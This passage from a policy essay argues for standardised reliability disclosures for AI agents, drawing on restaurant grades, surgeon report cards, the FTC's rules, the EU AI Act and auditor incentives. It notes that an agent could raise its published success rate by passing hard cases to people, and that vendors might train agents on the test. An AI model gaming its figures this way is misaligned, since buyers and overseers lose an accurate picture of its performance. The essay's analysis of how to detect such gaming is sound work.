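Older disclosure rules show how sellers respond. Erlei and colleagues summarise research that found that displaying hygiene grades prominently improved restaurants' practices and led more diners to choose cleaner restaurants. The best-known example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a letter grade since 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

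The health result didn't hold up when Daniel Ho and two colleagues rechecked it with more data in 2019. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, so illness fell afterwards in nearby counties too, including ones that hadn't changed their grading. Ho had earlier found that inspectors in San Diego gave almost every restaurant an A. A grade can change how sellers and inspectors behave without making customers much safer.

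Hospital report cards had a worse side effect. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. The states adjusted the rates for patients' health, but surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed. David Dranove and three colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, whose deaths would hurt their figures. Overall, health outcomes got worse, at least in the short run, particularly for the sickest patients.

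Agents could produce the same distortion. Suppose an agent gets 98% of 800 easy cases right and 60% of 200 hard ones. Its overall success rate is about 90%. If it passes all the hard cases to a person, its published rate rises to 98%, even though the agent hasn't improved. The buyer may want this, but also needs to know that staff will have to handle a fifth of the work.

Food labels are a more favourable example. Before the US made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, makers of low-fat salad dressings generally used them and makers of fattier ones often didn't. The economist Alan Mathios found that the fattiest dressings lost sales once every bottle carried a label. Shoppers apparently hadn't assumed the worst of the unlabelled bottles, so they learned something from the compulsory labels.

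### What an agent's disclosure could contain

The US already requires something similar from sellers of business opportunities, such as Air AI's resale licences. Under the FTC's Business Opportunity Rule, a seller who claims that buyers earn a certain amount must state the number and percentage of buyers who earned at least that much. The seller must also provide contact details for earlier customers at least seven days before anyone signs or pays. Air AI did neither, according to the FTC. The rule didn't stop the company, but it gave the FTC a charge that was easy to prove, because it is easier to show that a seller failed to provide a document than that it created a false impression.

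An agent vendor could publish a comparable performance statement that covers more than average accuracy. A disclosure for an imaginary invoice agent might look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated-run success | 500 invoices, each run eight times. Average success 94%. All eight runs succeeded on 81% of invoices. |
| Severe failures | In a separate test of 4,000 invoices, four wrong payments of over $1,000, or 1 per 1,000 tasks |
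| Cases passed to a person | 12% |
| Test conditions | English-language invoices from 60 suppliers, payments capped at $5,000, no human approval |
| Version | The model, the vendor's software and the date of the test |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the vendor changes the model |

The vendor would also have to define its terms. The 94% means much less if cases passed to a person count as successes. The rate of severe failures should come with a margin of error, because four failures in 4,000 tasks are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per 1,000.

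Test conditions matter because some lemons in the experiment had high scores. An agent that handles tidy English invoices may fail on handwritten ones, and a buyer can't tell this from a percentage. The expiry date is there because the product may change after testing. A buyer in a hurry would probably read only the first two rows, so those should use the same format for every vendor.

Such a disclosure would help third parties less than a hygiene grade helps diners. The diner who reads the grade is the one who may get sick, but a driver whose booking disappears never sees the disclosure for the rental firm's agent. A public record of severe failures could still help that driver indirectly, because insurers could use it to set premiums and courts to decide whether the firm was careless in choosing the agent.

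### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a disclosure, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Their providers must tell the companies that use them how accurate the systems are, how this was measured, and what could make them perform worse. The Act doesn't require providers to report results from repeated runs, the number of severe failures per thousand tasks, or an expiry date. An ordinary invoice or sales agent usually wouldn't count as high-risk.

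The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The Act separately requires providers to make clear when people are dealing with an AI. That could help someone work out that an agent handled their complaint, but not how often the agent gets complaints wrong.

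US state laws mostly address other risks, and none of the three described here was written to show buyers of ordinary business agents how often those agents fail. California requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic dangers. Utah requires some businesses to tell customers they are talking to an AI if the customers ask. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, was closer to a reliability rule because it required developers of high-risk systems to explain to business customers how they had evaluated performance, but the legislature later postponed it.

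Federal policy could discourage states from going further. In its July proposal, the FTC warns companies against altering AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A rule that only required vendors to publish test results should be easier to defend, because vendors could comply without changing the agent's answers.

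### Gaming the figures

Vendors would have a strong incentive to improve their published figures with the least effort, for example by choosing easy tasks, training an agent on the test, or classifying a serious mistake as minor. An outside tester could prevent some of this by choosing new tasks and keeping them secret until the test. A fixed definition of severity, such as a wrong payment above a stated sum, would make severity harder to dispute. Publishing the share of cases that the agent passes to a person would expose vendors who improve their figures by having the agent avoid hard cases.

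Some gaming would remain, since vendors might neglect whatever the disclosure left out, such as privacy. Adding more items would reduce this risk but make the disclosure harder to read. It is probably best to put a few figures at the top and the detailed results underneath, where specialists and rivals can look for problems.

### The cost to small vendors

Severe failures are expensive to measure because they are rare. Showing that they occur in fewer than one in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without one, which would cost $60,000 at $20 per check. Like other fixed costs of testing, this is hardest on small vendors. A startup with ten customers would have to recover $6,000 from each.

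Regulators could reduce the burden of disclosure by letting vendors answer "not measured". This answer requires no testing, and it would stop buyers from mistaking an untested agent for a tested one. A vendor that had run the test and disliked the result would have to publish it or lie, and lying would risk FTC enforcement. But a vendor might avoid testing so that it could truthfully answer "not measured". Regulators could therefore limit the option to agents that can't do much harm and require measured figures for those that move money or delete records.

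Vendors with live customers could also collect results from real work as they go. A vendor whose agent handles 10,000 refunds a month could have people check a random sample and count the serious errors customers report. Reported errors would understate the true number, since some customers never notice a mistake, but counting them would cost much less than a laboratory test.

### Certifiers that want repeat business

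Many buyers would rather trust a certificate than read test results. Erlei and colleagues cite experiments in which buyers paid noticeably more for quality that a credible outsider had verified. The agent market lacks this reward for reliability. But if vendors choose and pay their certifier, a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued risky mortgage securities also paid for the ratings.

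Changing how auditors are paid can help. In 2013 Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues published a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

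An agent certifier could work the same way, with vendors paying into a fund that assigns testers and has a second team repeat some of the tests. This would be hard to do if certification were voluntary, because a vendor that feared a strict tester could leave the fund and hire a more lenient one. The FTC's 1984 policy offers a partial safeguard, since it says that approval by a self-regulatory body doesn't automatically protect a company from prosecution. If the FTC treated private certificates the same way, a vendor that bought one from a lenient tester could still have to produce the evidence behind its claim.
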